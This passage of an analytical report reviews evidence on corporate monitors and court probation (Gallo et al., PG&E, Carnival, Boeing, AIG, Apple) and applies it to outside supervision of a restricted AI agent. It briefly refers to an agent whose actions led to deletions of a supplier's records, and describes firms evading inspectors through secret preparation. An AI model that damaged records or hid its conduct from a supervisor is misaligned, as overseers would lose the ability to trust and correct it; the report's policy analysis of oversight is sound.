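Even while Rite Aid was in business, the order applied to it and not to the two vendors that supplied the technology, which could go on selling it to other retailers. Barring the logistics firm from using its agent would have the same limitation, which would matter if the fault was in the model.

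## Did monitors and probation change how firms behaved?

Instead of restricting the agent, the developer could leave it running and have an outsider watch it. Companies have worked under this kind of supervision for decades, so their record should show whether it improves behaviour. There was little evidence that it did when Lisa Monaco, then Deputy Attorney General, called monitors "an effective means of reducing the risk of repeat misconduct" in 2021. Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023) believed that their study, *Out of Site, Out of Mind?*, was the first to test with data whether monitors reduce later violations. They found that monitors help while they are there, but that the benefit fades after they leave. There is even less evidence on court-ordered probation.

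### What a count of violations leaves out

Researchers can count only the corporate offences that an authority discovers and acts on, so the number may fall because companies behave better or because the authority investigates less.

Convictions are an especially poor measure of corporate crime. Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022), in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, reviewed thirty years of U.S. Sentencing Commission records and counted 304 organizations sentenced in fiscal 2000 but only 90 in fiscal 2021. Between those years, prosecutors began settling with many large companies instead, and the Commission's figures leave those agreements out, so the drop doesn't mean that corporate crime fell by 70%.

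Gallo and colleagues used a much broader source, the nonprofit Good Jobs First's Violation Tracker, which collects penalty cases from 47 federal agencies. It includes civil and regulatory breaches as well as crimes, so a fine for an unsafe workplace and a foreign bribery case each count as one violation. The firms in the study had 8,820 violations between 2000 and 2019. About 37% concerned employment and 25% the environment. Foreign bribery was the most common reason for the agreements but made up only 2% of the violations.

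The study therefore measures how well a firm obeyed the law in general, more than whether it repeated its original offence. The results hardly changed when the researchers left out violations of the same type as the original one. That could mean a monitor appointed over bribery also makes a firm more careful about factory safety. It also means the main result provides little evidence about bribery.

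### Comparing the changes

The study covers 193 agreements that the Justice Department made with publicly listed companies from 2001 to 2019. Fifty-nine of them, or 31%, required a monitor. The firms in the other 134 agreements are the comparison group. They had also promised to reform and faced prosecution if they broke their promises, so the study tests only what a monitor adds to an agreement.

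A difference-in-differences comparison measures how much violations changed at monitored firms and at unmonitored firms, then compares the two changes. This is meant to avoid two problems. Comparing a monitored firm only with its own past would be misleading, because violations can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the monitor, such as a new government that enforces the law more strictly. Comparing the two groups at a single moment would also be misleading, because they may have had different records all along.

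In their simplest analysis, Gallo and colleagues compared violations while the agreement was in force with violations in the period up to the end of the original offence. Violations rose by about 12% at firms without a monitor, although this rise could be due to chance, and fell by about 14% at firms with one. Monitored firms therefore had about 23% fewer violations than they would have had if they had changed like the others. When the researchers also allowed for other duties in the agreements, such as changes to the board, the estimated reduction ranged from 18% to 25%.

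The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the monitors. Nobody can check that directly, but the researchers found no significant difference between the groups' trends before the agreements, which is consistent with the assumption.

They translate the 18–25% into 8 to 12 fewer violations per firm, against an average of 46. Those numbers make the effect look bigger than it was. The 46 violations are spread over twenty years, whereas the average monitorship lasted 31 months. At that rate a firm would commit about six violations in 31 months, and 18–25% of six is between one and one and a half. A few firms with very long records also pull the average up. The median firm had 20 violations in the whole period, so for a firm like that the monitor's presence went with less than one fewer. (The percentages are approximate in any case, because the study added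 one to each year's count before taking logarithms, and this matters when counts are so low.)

Chicago Booth, the business school where Tomy works, summarized an earlier version of the study as finding that monitors made further illegal conduct 18–25% less likely. But the study estimated the number of violations, not the chance that a firm would commit one.

### After the monitor leaves

The benefit did not clearly outlast the agreement. The table gives the estimates from four ways of choosing or weighting the comparison firms.

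| Comparison firms | Violations while the agreement was in force | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All firms without a monitor | 18–25% lower | 3–10% lower |
| Firms similar in size, payment, board independence and other traits | 23–25% lower | 10–14% lower |
| All firms, weighted so that the group resembles the monitored firms | 25–32% lower | Between 9% lower and 2% higher |
| Firms whose agreements had similar wording | 18–19% lower | About 2% lower |

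None of the figures in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero, and Gallo and colleagues conclude that firms returned to their earlier levels of violations. That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the data support. In the simplest version of the analysis, the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% fewer violations to 12% more for the period after the agreement, and from about 37% fewer to 6% fewer for the period with the monitor. These intervals overlap a good deal, and the data are compatible with either a small lasting improvement or none.

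Later violations did not become milder either, judging by the penalties. Firms that had been through a monitorship paid no less per violation afterwards than the other firms did.

The paper gives little attention to one result that may matter more for lasting change. When an agreement had ordered changes to a firm's accounting, such as new internal controls, violations after it ended were about a quarter to a third lower than at firms whose agreements had no such order. For agreements that ordered changes to the board, the difference was about 15 to 24%. Adding a monitor did not make either effect significantly larger. So lasting changes to a firm's controls may do more in the long run than a temporary monitor.

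This finding is tentative, because prosecutors did not assign these duties at random and the researchers did not set out to test them. At least one result from the same calculations is hard to believe. In the comparison of all firms, agreements in which the company waived some of its legal rights were followed by about 49% more violations than agreements without a waiver. All but ten of the agreements contained such a waiver, so the figure probably reflects something odd about those ten.

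### Were the monitored firms different to begin with?

Prosecutors assign monitors to the firms that worry them. Firms that disclosed their own wrongdoing were about 20 percentage points less likely to get a monitor. Firms that made the largest payments were 33 to 42 points more likely to get one than firms that made the smallest. Firms with fewer independent directors were also more likely to get one, while size, debt and profitability made no clear difference.

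The monitored firms might have improved without a monitor, either because they had behaved unusually badly before their agreements or because their managers were more frightened. The first two kinds of matching in the table are meant to address this by making the groups alike in traits that researchers can observe. For the third, the researchers removed the passages about the monitor and compared the wording of the rest of each agreement, so that each firm was matched with one that had promised much the same reforms. The estimate barely held up and was not significant at the usual 5% level. In a further test, matching firms on an integrity score, which another research team had derived from what executives said to investors, again gave similar results.

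Matching can't control for traits that nobody recorded. The observable traits explained only about 17 to 28% of the variation in who got a monitor. Gallo and colleagues think much of the rest depended on politics and on which prosecutors had the case. Monitors were common under President Obama, fell out of favour in President Trump's first term and returned under Monaco. To the extent that they are right, this helps the study, because politics has little to do with how a particular firm was going to behave. But prosecutors also met the companies' executives and formed opinions, which no database contains, about whether the companies would clean up without supervision.

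The researchers estimate that hidden differences would have to matter between 2 and 32 times as much as the observed ones to explain away the whole effect. The upper end of that range is very reassuring, but the lower end is less so, given how much prosecutors know that researchers don't.

The timing is better evidence. These firms seem to have improved during the agreement and slipped back when it ended, whereas a firm that was only recovering from an unusually bad period would probably have stayed better. The cause of the improvement therefore probably ended at about the same time as the monitorship. The monitor is the obvious explanation, but fear of prosecution is another possible one. That fear may have been strongest among executives who had committed the worst offences, and it would also have eased when the agreement expired.

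### Did the authorities look away?

Agencies may instead have caused the drop in recorded violations by not inspecting firms while they had monitors, then resuming inspections afterwards. Recorded violations would then fall and rise again even if the firms' conduct never changed.

Gallo and colleagues first checked whether other authorities or shareholders had also taken action over the original misconduct. Such action had been taken in 92% of the cases with a monitor and 87% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. We can learn little from this about whether monitors changed how firms behaved, because it concerns the original offence and not later ones.

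In the second, more relevant check, the researchers counted inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency and found no significant fall while the monitor was present. However, among firms that the agency inspected at least once in the study period, the estimate was 23% fewer inspections. That is about as large as the fall in violations, and the data are too noisy to rule out a drop of that size. After the agreement ended, violations came back, but the estimate for inspections was still 20% lower. A shortage of inspections therefore probably doesn't explain the pattern, at least for environmental violations. The study has no such check for employment violations, which were the largest group.

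Undetected violations could also distort the result in the other direction. Some of the problems a monitor finds will reach the authorities and lead to penalties, which would raise the count, so the true improvement would be larger than 18–25%. But a firm may also learn to hide violations from a monitor who is in the building every day. A count of penalties doesn't show whether a firm has stopped breaking the law or only become better at appearing to comply.

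Dates may also distort the results, because an agency can take years to penalise a violation. If the database dates a case by its penalty, some violations that appear after a monitor left may have happened during the monitorship. That would make the monitor seem more effective during its term, and less effective afterwards, than it really was.

### Talking about compliance

A monitor's main job is to improve a company's compliance program, so Gallo and colleagues tried to measure whether attitudes inside the firms had changed. They analyzed only the question-and-answer part of the calls in which executives discuss results with investors, because executives are less likely to have rehearsed it. They used a language model to find words that tend to occur in the same contexts as "ethics" and "compliance", and based each firm's score on how often those words came up.

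The scores of monitored firms rose by 24 to 28% relative to the others while the monitor was there. The estimates for the period after the monitor left are slightly higher, but they are less precise and no longer statistically significant. The paper reports that the improvement disappeared, but its figures don't show whether the change lasted.

The researchers also conclude that monitors reduced violations through these norms, but the evidence for that is weak. The estimated effect through norms is only about 0.015, on a scale where violations fell by roughly 0.2 to 0.3. It is also positive, which, read literally, would mean that more talk of ethics led to slightly more violations. The sign may be a printing error, but the estimate is hard to rely on.

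The talk might also change simply because investors are likely to ask about compliance when a company has just paid a large penalty and has a government-appointed monitor. The executives have to answer, whatever they privately think.

Longer monitorships, and those whose monitor had done the job before, were associated with changes in norms that appeared to last. About a quarter of the 57 monitors the researchers could identify had such experience. This comparison covers only monitored firms, relies on what executives said, and produced mostly borderline results. When the researchers repeated the test with violations, neither the length of the monitorship nor the monitor's experience made a significant difference, though they note that with so few firms they might have missed a real effect.

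### The price of a monitor

Companies rarely publish what they pay for a monitorship. Gallo and colleagues estimate from press reports and conversations with lawyers that one costs $30 million to $50 million on average. They mention one that reportedly cost $130 million. The monitor's own fees would come to about $8 million to $11 million, assuming full-time work at $1,500 to $2,000 an hour for 31 months. Most of the rest pays for the monitor's team of lawyers, accountants and consultants. The total is about 2% of the average firm's yearly net income.

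That is a lot of money for one fewer recorded violation. It could still be worth paying if the violation would have been serious, or if the monitor prevented others that no agency would have discovered. The study can't settle this, and it does not include a full comparison of costs and benefits.

Monitors may also make firms more timid. Monitored firms spent less on research during the agreement than the comparison firms did, and afterwards they applied for fewer patents. The paper reports the difference as 43 patents, but the estimate is in logarithms and works out at 43%. The value of the patents, measured by the stock market's reaction to them, fell by 56%. These effects are large but imprecise, and none is statistically significant at the 5% level. Since the fall in patents appeared only after the monitor had gone, it could reflect projects that managers had earlier decided not to start,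 or something else that happened to these firms.

Gallo and colleagues suggest that such costs may explain why managers drop their commitment to compliance once nobody is checking. However, they don't test whether the firms that lost most were the ones whose managers did this.

### What prosecution agreements do by themselves

The same data suggest that signing an agreement without a monitor did not noticeably improve a firm's general conduct. Violations at these firms were, if anything, slightly higher during the agreement than before the original offence ended.

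The study gives only a hint of what agreements achieve, because every firm in it had one. Measuring their effect would require comparing these firms with similar ones that prosecutors convicted or let go without conditions. Firms may also have reported more of their own violations once they had promised to cooperate, which would hide any improvement in their behavior.

### Probation

Gallo and colleagues call the time an agreement is in force the "probation period". The term is confusing because no court had sentenced these firms, so the results are not evidence about organizational probation. The study also covers large listed companies, whereas courts mostly put small ones on probation.

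Grilli and colleagues report that courts sentenced 4,946 organizations between fiscal 1992 and 2021 and put 69% of them on probation, for an average of 39 months. Many of these probation terms probably involved little active reform. Since fiscal 2000, courts have ordered only about a fifth of convicted organizations to set up a compliance program, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission counted 18 such orders in 2025.

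Some figures in the records look like reoffending rates. Over the thirty years, 21% of sentenced organizations had a history of misconduct, counting civil and administrative findings as well as crimes. In fiscal 2025, the share was 8%, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission. Of the 36 organizations whose fines the court calculated under the main guidelines that year, two had a recent record of similar violations, and none had broken an earlier court order or a condition of probation.

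These figures don't show that companies on probation rarely offend again, because they cover only the past records of organizations that have just been sentenced. To find a reoffending rate, researchers would have to take every organization put on probation in, say, 2015 and follow it for several years. The records also leave out undetected offenses, so if 50 of 200 companies on probation offended again without getting caught, those 50 would not appear as repeat offenders.

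The data have other gaps. The main fine guidelines don't apply to most environmental crimes, the most common kind of offence in 2025, so the count of broken conditions leaves out many relevant cases. A large company that offends again may settle and so never enter the data. Some companies cannot reoffend because they no longer exist, though their owners can start new ones with clean records. Grilli and colleagues found that 18% of organizations were already defunct when they were sentenced and another 13% were in financial stress.

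Even a proper follow-up would need a comparison group. Some companies receive probation because they have offended before, so if they later did better or worse than the others, probation might not be the cause.

Scholars have studied which organizations receive probation. *Organizational Probation Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines* analysed 271 organizations sentenced from 1993 to 1996, and Homer's *Examining Corporate Blameworthiness in Relation to Federal Organizational Sentencing for Probation* (2020) analysed 1,224 organizations from 2011 to 2018. Both relied on U.S. Sentencing Commission records, which do not follow a company after its sentence, so neither study can isolate how probation affects later conduct.

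The evidence for compliance programs, the main reform that probation can impose, has a similar weakness. Grilli and colleagues suggest that the lack of an effective program may contribute to prosecutions, since 90% of sentenced organizations had no program. But 70% of them had fewer than 50 employees, and small firms that never break the law may well have no formal program either. In fiscal 2021, 58% of sentenced organizations had a program, so having one on paper does not guarantee that a firm will obey the law.

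A better test might use the rule that requires probation for companies with 50 or more employees and no compliance program. Researchers could compare companies just above that size with companies just below it. But the two groups' probation rates might be too similar to learn from, because courts put so many small companies on probation anyway.

On current evidence, having a monitor present probably reduces the violations that authorities record by about a fifth, or roughly one violation for most firms. The improvement can't be relied on to last after the monitor leaves, although the data don't exclude a small lasting gain. Courts often impose probation, but these records don't show whether it works.

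## How corporate supervision fails

Monitors help modestly on average, but some companies did terribly under supervision. One utility pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter over a fire it started while on federal probation. A cruise company secretly prepared its ships for the court's inspectors, and did so again after a judge ordered it to stop. Famous failures like these are useful for learning how supervision fails, though not for estimating how often. In most of them, an outsider could have noticed a warning sign.

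### Too little power and knowledge

In September 2010 a gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, exploded in San Bruno and killed eight people. A jury convicted the company of six felonies in 2016, and the following January a court put it on probation for five years and gave it a monitor. According to the monitor's final report, reproduced in *Prepared Testimony of Thomas Long and Sylvie Ashford* (2024), the monitor was originally assigned to oversee 15 technical requirements for the gas business, the ethics program and the company's general efforts to become safer. Wildfires were outside its scope.

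PG&E's power lines soon did far more harm than its gas pipes. Wildfires the company caused killed 22 people in 2017. In November 2018 the Camp Fire destroyed the town of Paradise, and PG&E later pleaded guilty to manslaughter over it. Judge William Alsup, who oversaw the probation, did not extend the monitor's work to wildfires until late 2018 and early 2019. Anyone who compared the monitor's tasks with the causes of the latest deaths could have spotted the gap a year earlier.

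Alsup had thought of one effective measure but did not impose it. After the 2017 fires, he proposed that PG&E cut power to any line with dangerous trees beside it before windstorms. PG&E objected that its customers depended on electricity, and he reluctantly settled for urging the company to do so. PG&E then voluntarily adopted a similar program, and in 2019 its local distribution lines started no fires despite severe storms, although a larger transmission line did. When customers complained about the outages, PG&E loosened its criteria for cutting power. In 2020 a tree fell on a live line during a windstorm and started a fire that killed four people.

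A company can relax a voluntary safeguard when it becomes inconvenient, but it must ask a judge before relaxing a condition of probation. Judges are understandably reluctant to impose such a condition on a company that millions of people rely on. A supervisor who wanted to pause an AI agent used by thousands of businesses would face the same difficulty.

The supervisors also lacked information, partly because PG&E did too. It left nearly all its tree inspection and clearance to contractors, and after fires it had to beg them for records. In July 2019 the monitor identified 3,280 potentially dangerous trees that PG&E's program seemed to have missed along 71 miles of line, according to Courthouse News. The Los Angeles Times' *PG&E didn't prioritize meaningfully reducing fire risk, monitor says* (2020) reports that PG&E, in its rush to meet inspection targets, had counted stretches of line with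 few trees or none, so its count had little to do with the danger. It had also failed to do climbing inspections of 967 transmission structures in high-risk areas before the peak fire season.

Even in the fifth year, PG&E was slow to turn off the power. In July 2021 it left a ten-mile line live for more than nine hours while its staff looked for a fault, although the only customer still receiving power had a backup battery. A tree that had fallen against the line heated up and started the second-largest wildfire in California's history. PG&E then adjusted its equipment to cut power faster in high-risk areas. Alsup thought this change would have prevented the fire if made earlier.

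In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Final Comments of District Court Upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (2022), Alsup wrote that he had to "acknowledge failure". By his count, PG&E had set at least 31 wildfires while on probation, burning nearly 24,000 structures and killing 113 people. He estimated that the company was still at least seven years from catching up on its tree work. But the closest legal authority suggested that probation couldn't last longer than five years. Prosecutors declined to seek an extension because no binding case law supported one, according to University of San Diego's *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate* (2022), and Alsup would not extend it on his own initiative.

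The gas business did much better. After 2010 no gas pipeline explosion killed or injured a PG&E customer, and the monitor called the improvement sustained and substantial, though some of it had begun before the monitor arrived. In its *Response to Request for a Final Report* (2021), PG&E credited its dialogue with the court for numerous concrete safety measures. Supervision seems to have worked best where the court had set specific tasks from the start. PG&E had five chief executives and at least 45 directors in four and a half years, which can't have helped, because many of the people who made promises to the monitor left before they could keep them.

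### Preparing for the inspector

An inspector sees a ship briefly and has to assume the crew runs it the same way all year. Carnival, the cruise company, took advantage of this. Its subsidiary Princess Cruise Lines had pleaded guilty to deliberately dumping oily waste at sea and covering it up. In April 2017 a court fined Princess $40 million and put it on probation for five years. Ships from all of Carnival's lines that used US ports had to follow an environmental plan, and an outside auditor and a court-appointed monitor checked the ships.

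Carnival sent undisclosed teams to ships before these inspections, partly to avoid bad findings, according to the Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines and its Parent Company Plead Guilty*. When this became known in December 2017, Judge Patricia Seitz ordered the company to stop and added inspections. Carnival soon started a second secret program.

In June 2019 Carnival admitted six breaches of probation. Besides the secret visits, staff had falsified training records on two ships and thrown plastic into Bahamian waters. The company had also asked prosecutors to change the definition of a "major non-conformity", the plan's term for a serious failure. They refused and told it to go to the court, but it then asked the Coast Guard. An outsider could have taken that as a warning, because a company that expects to meet a standard has less reason to try to change it.

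The concealment made this cosmetic compliance, because it could lead the auditors to mistake a prepared ship for an ordinary one. Cleaning up before an inspection isn't wrong in itself, since the ship does end up cleaner. A supervisor can look for such concealment by comparing the results of announced and surprise visits. Under the 2019 settlement, Carnival paid another $20 million and accepted 15 audits a year on top of the existing total of about 37. The extra audits make it harder to hide problems only if the company can't predict which ships the auditors will visit.

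Carnival's own investigators could have found problems between audits, but managers limited what they could investigate and delayed their draft reports. The company had been told repeatedly since the first year of probation that its internal investigations were inadequate. In October 2021 the monitor and the auditor blamed a culture that "seeks to minimize or avoid" unwelcome information, including information that threatened top leaders. Princess admitted in January 2022 that it had violated its probation and paid a $1 million fine, according to the Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines Pleads Guilty to Second Revocation of Probation*. The investigators now had to report to a committee of the board, and managers had less power to remove the head of investigations.

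The monitor and the auditor did a good job of uncovering Carnival's problems. But it took almost the whole original five-year term to make the company fix a weakness they had known about from the beginning.

### Empty threats

Prosecutors often agree to defer a case against a company to protect its employees, shareholders and customers. If the company then breaks the agreement, prosecuting it would still hurt those people, so prosecutors may be no more willing to do so than before.

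In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States over the 737 MAX, an airliner involved in two crashes that killed 346 people. They deferred the case under an agreement that left Boeing to improve its compliance program without an independent monitor, which was a warning sign. The dates below come from the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

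| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Prosecutors found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design and enforce a program to prevent and detect fraud |
| July 2024 | Boeing and the prosecutors proposed a guilty plea |
| December 2024 | Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement |
| May 2025 | Prosecutors signed a non-prosecution agreement instead |
| November 2025 | O'Connor granted their request to dismiss the charge |
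| May 2026 | An appeals court refused to rehear the victims' families' challenge |

O'Connor had rejected the plea partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor, according to The Texas Lawbook, but his decision led to weaker supervision. It left Boeing free to dispute the reasons for charging it, and a new president took office during the six months of renegotiation (Fortune, 2025). Boeing agreed to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion, but it could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor, Fortune (2025) reported when the case ended.

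The Standard's *US judge approves Trump administration's decision to drop Boeing criminal case* reports the government's argument that Boeing had improved and that the Federal Aviation Administration was supervising it more closely. O'Connor replied that Boeing had failed to reform on its own under the first agreement, and that its own consultant was now supposed to fix the problem. He seems right, although closer attention from the aviation regulator might do more for passengers than a monitor concerned with fraud.

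The families got little help from the courts. The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court that covers Texas, held that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights as victims. It also held that their challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement. The families' lawyer complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023.

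Prosecutors rarely punish a company for breaching a deferred or non-prosecution agreement. In *Soft on Corporate Crime* (2019), the advocacy group Public Citizen reviewed 535 such agreements made since 1992 and found only seven cases in which the Justice Department had acted on a breach. The department extended the agreement in four cases and prosecuted the company in three. Public Citizen also lists 38 companies that faced another federal criminal case after an agreement, 24 of which received at least one more agreement.

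Public Citizen's figures can't establish its conclusion that the agreements fail to prevent reoffending. If every other company had only one agreement, the 38 with more than one were about 8% of the total, and nobody knows how many would have reoffended after a conviction. A new case may also concern conduct that predates the earlier agreement. The findings are better evidence of how prosecutors enforce the agreements. Public Citizen identified 21 companies that had apparently breached theirs, and found that the Department had held none of them to account for the breach.

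Penalties may also be too uniform to reward good conduct. In *DPA Discounts*, Haugh and McCartney studied more than ten years of agreements in foreign bribery cases. In four out of five, prosecutors set the penalty below the bottom of the guideline range, usually by about 25%. A company's culpability score, which is meant to match the penalty to the wrongdoing, did not significantly affect the result.

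Prosecutors argue that the agreements spare innocent people and can change a company's culture. Companies with agreements also paid more on average in 2021, about $142 million compared with about $11 million in other corporate cases, although they tend to be larger companies.

Extending an agreement can be sensible when new problems come to light. The British bank Standard Chartered settled in 2012 over payments that evaded US sanctions. In August 2014 New York's Department of Financial Services announced a $300 million penalty because a monitor had found that the bank's software was failing to flag high-risk payments. Federal prosecutors extended their own agreement with the bank that December. Without a monitor, the fault might have stayed hidden. But by 2019 Public Citizen had listed five extensions for the bank, as well as four deferred prosecution agreements and one non-prosecution agreement,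 so the bank can't have been very afraid of prosecution by then.

### Secret reports

Most monitors' reports go only to the company and the authorities. If something goes wrong later, outsiders can't tell whether the monitor missed the problem or officials ignored a warning.

The insurer AIG accepted James Cole, a lawyer, as its monitor in January 2005. His first job was to review certain transactions at AIG's financial products subsidiary, and he filed reports for about four years. In 2008 the same subsidiary nearly bankrupted AIG, and US taxpayers provided $182.5 billion to rescue the company. Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, blames transactions that Cole was supposed to track. But Ford and Hess (2011), in *Corporate Monitorships and New Governance Regulation*, note that the monitorship had nothing to do with credit default swaps, the contracts behind the collapse.

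Cole's reports might settle the question, but the public can't read them. A reporter asked for them in 2011 and won in the trial court. In 2013 an appeals court reversed that decision because it did not regard the reports as judicial or public records.

A similar dispute arose over HSBC, a British bank that settled a money-laundering case in 2012. Haugh and McCartney mention that the trial judge accepted the agreement reluctantly because he thought it lenient. In 2016, after a customer asked to see the monitor's report, the judge ordered a redacted version released. The federal appeals court in New York overruled him in 2017, holding that the report was not a judicial document. The public therefore had to rely on the bank and the prosecutors for accounts of the bank's progress.

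Secrecy also makes it easier for officials to neglect the reports. In 2009 Congress's auditors found that the Justice Department had lost 12 reports from seven monitors and could not find copies of two agreements. Dan Ray, a forensic accountant who twice served as a monitor, told Daily Journal that he rarely got feedback during his first appointment, which began in 2005. By his second, in 2012, officials were reading his reports and meeting him to discuss them. An outsider could have seen this risk at the start by asking who would receive the reports and whether anyone had to respond.

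Monitors can't easily learn from each other because their reports are secret. Ford and Hess, in *Can Corporate Monitorships Improve Corporate Compliance?*, describe an earlier version of this problem among trustees whom courts appointed to rid labour unions of organised crime. The trustees published no reports and had little contact with each other, so each had to work out a strategy alone.

There is a good argument for some confidentiality. Several people told Ford and Hess that employees speak more openly when they know their words won't become public. Companies also worry that shareholders will use the reports to sue them. These concerns justify removing names and sensitive details, but not keeping a whole report secret indefinitely. Britain is more open about the agreements themselves. A judge must find the terms fair, reasonable and proportionate, and the final agreement becomes public.

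### Paperwork and dependence

In 2008 Ford and Hess interviewed ten people who had served as monitors and ten prosecutors, regulators and compliance consultants. They found that monitors with almost identical instructions did very different jobs. One interviewed people at every level of the company. Another checked only the technical details of the compliance program and internal controls, because he thought corporate culture could not be measured and the phrase had no real meaning. Yet the government had publicly blamed a corrupt culture for the offences of the company he monitored. Any official who had compared that announcement with the monitor's work would have seen the mismatch.

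A monitorship can be undemanding even if nobody is corrupt. Paperwork is easier to check than conduct, and neither the monitor nor the company has much reason to look beyond the paperwork. Ford and Hess worry that monitors come to see the company as a client. The company pays them, works closely with them and may have helped to choose them. Many are former prosecutors who now defend companies. The prosecutors on the case may also want to move on to the next one.

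The consultants thought that former prosecutors tend to blame wrongdoing on employees who don't know the rules, and to overlook managers who press them to hit targets. The consultants may want the work themselves, but a survey that Ford and Hess cite gives their view some support. Of more than 5,000 employees, over half blamed misconduct on organisational factors such as pressure to meet business targets, while only a third blamed employees who bent the rules for personal gain.

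Ford and Hess's interviews with corporate monitors reveal possible weaknesses, but not how common they are. Only nine of the 32 monitors they contacted agreed to talk, and no company replied. Ford and Hess also had no data on whether the monitorships worked. The Justice Department has since tightened its rules for selecting monitors, but monitors still depend financially on the companies they oversee.

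Some of the interviews also support using monitors. One interviewee said that a company loses momentum once a crisis has passed, and that an outsider with a deadline can keep it working on reforms. But when the monitorship ended, hardly anyone checked what it had achieved. Another interviewee said that people might never find out whether the agreement had worked unless the company got caught again.

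### Disputes over scope and cost

Apple fought its court-appointed monitor from the start. In 2013 Judge Denise Cote found that the company had conspired with five publishers to fix e-book prices. She appointed Michael Bromwich, a former Justice Department inspector general, to review Apple's antitrust training and compliance. About three months later, Apple's lawyers asked her to remove him, alleging that he was biased, had tried to expand his mandate and was demanding too much money.

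Daily Journal reports that Bromwich complained in April 2014 that Apple was not cooperating. Cote said that the company was trying to slow the process, "if not stonewall". By October he described a more constructive relationship, but Apple was still rejecting some of his requests and ignoring others. It had also failed to give its board his first report. Arguments over interviews use up the monitor's time, so a company can weaken supervision without openly refusing it. Outsiders could see Apple's delays because the court published redacted versions of Bromwich's reports.

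Companies sometimes have good reason to complain about their monitors. A monitor who bills by the hour can earn more by expanding the job. In 2007 Chris Christie, then the chief federal prosecutor in New Jersey, chose his former boss John Ashcroft to monitor the medical device company Zimmer, for fees that might have reached $52 million. After several such controversies, the Justice Department issued guidelines in 2008 that stressed monitors' independence and the limited scope of their work. In 2010 it told prosecutors to state in each agreement what role the Department would play in resolving disputes between the monitor and the company.

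Ray tried to avoid such disputes by limiting his role. When he found a suspicious transaction, he asked the company how it would respond rather than investigating it himself. This keeps costs down, but it relies on the company's own investigators, and at Carnival they were not free to do their job.

### Political reversals

A monitor's authority also depends on whether the government still wants monitors. In 2008, about 40% of deferred and non-prosecution agreements included a monitor. The share then fell to about 25%, and only three of the 12 agreements in the first half of 2014 included one.

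The policy has since changed direction several times. In 2018 the Justice Department's Criminal Division told prosecutors to impose a monitor only where there was a clear need and the benefits outweighed the costs. In 2021 Monaco withdrew guidance that discouraged monitors, and in 2025 Galeotti made them harder to justify again. That year the Criminal Division also reviewed existing monitorships and ended some early, including those at the mining company Glencore. The 2026 policy spares companies a monitor if they report their own misconduct and meet its other conditions.

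These changes give companies a reason to stall. Boeing benefited from the delay in its talks, though there is no evidence that it dragged them out to wait for a new administration. An outsider can see the risk in advance if a monitorship will run past the next presidential election and the Justice Department can end it on its own. Courts offer little protection against this. In the Boeing case, the Fifth Circuit held that the victims' rights law did not let it review the substance of a decision to dismiss a prosecution.

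Court-ordered probation is somewhat safer because a judge controls it. Even so, Alsup would not consider extending PG&E's probation unless prosecutors asked him to.

Governments are entitled to change their policies, and the cost of monitors is a legitimate concern. Ending a monitorship early makes sense if the company has completed its reforms and can prove it. If the only reason is a new policy, the company may leave supervision with the original problem unsolved.

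## Putting an AI system under supervision and deciding when to end it

The developer in the opening case could restore the agent's old permissions on condition that an outsider watches it. Monitored companies had 18–25% fewer recorded violations while the monitor was there but no clear benefit afterwards, so anyone who puts an AI agent under supervision should plan from the start for what happens when the supervision ends. They also need a good reason to appoint an outsider, because supervision costs money and some developers may not need it.

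### Whether a supervisor would add anything

Arlen and Kahan think prosecutors should impose reforms on a particular guilty firm, including a monitor, only if its top managers gained personally from tolerating the wrongdoing or from weak policing. An executive whose bonus depends on this year's sales, for example, may prefer not to know how the sales staff get them. Arlen and Kahan call this problem "policing agency costs". If a firm is too poor to pay an adequate fine, or needs more specific duties, they would rather change the general rules.

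Prosecutors can't observe executives' motives directly, but some facts suggest that the problem is absent or has passed. One shareholder may control the firm and have good reason to supervise its managers closely. The managers may have promptly investigated their suspicions and reported what they found. Or the firm may have changed hands since the offence. Where the problem remains, Arlen and Kahan would accept either precise duties for specific people who can expect to be held responsible for a breach, or a transfer of the policing to outsiders such as independent directors or a monitor. An order that the head of deployment personally approve every new permission for the agent would be a duty of the first kind, while an order to "strengthen the safety culture" would meet neither description.

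The test doesn't fit AI developers perfectly. A controlling founder has reason to protect the company's money, but the law may not make harm to a supplier's records expensive enough to give the founder reason to protect those too. When the US government accused Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, of discriminatory advertising, the civil penalty was $115,054, the legal maximum according to the Justice Department's page on the case. Arlen and Kahan could reply that Congress should raise the maximum, but the officials handling a case can't wait for that.

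The test is also about motives, and honest managers can still be wrong about whether they have fixed an AI agent. An outsider may therefore need to check the company, the agent, or both. A developer that concealed the deletions needs both checks, but one that reported them the same day may need only an independent test of the agent, which costs less and can stop once the evidence is good enough.

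### Two algorithms under supervision

Outsiders have already supervised algorithms for years at a time. The Meta case, from June 2022, concerned housing ads. A landlord may ask Meta to show an ad to everybody in a city, but Meta's software chooses which of them see it. The government alleged that the software based this choice partly on race, sex and other protected characteristics.

Meta denied wrongdoing and settled. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required it to build a Variance Reduction System, which makes the audience that sees a housing ad more like the audience eligible to see it. An outside reviewer would check the results against numerical targets. The settlement would lapse if the two sides couldn't agree on those targets, but they did so in January 2023.

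The other case was private and involved Upstart, a lending platform that uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans, partly from data about borrowers' education. In 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, argued that people who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more for loans because of their choice of college. Upstart disputed this. That December it agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to make the law firm Relman Colfax its monitor. Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), describes how the monitorship ended.

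### Appointing and paying the monitor
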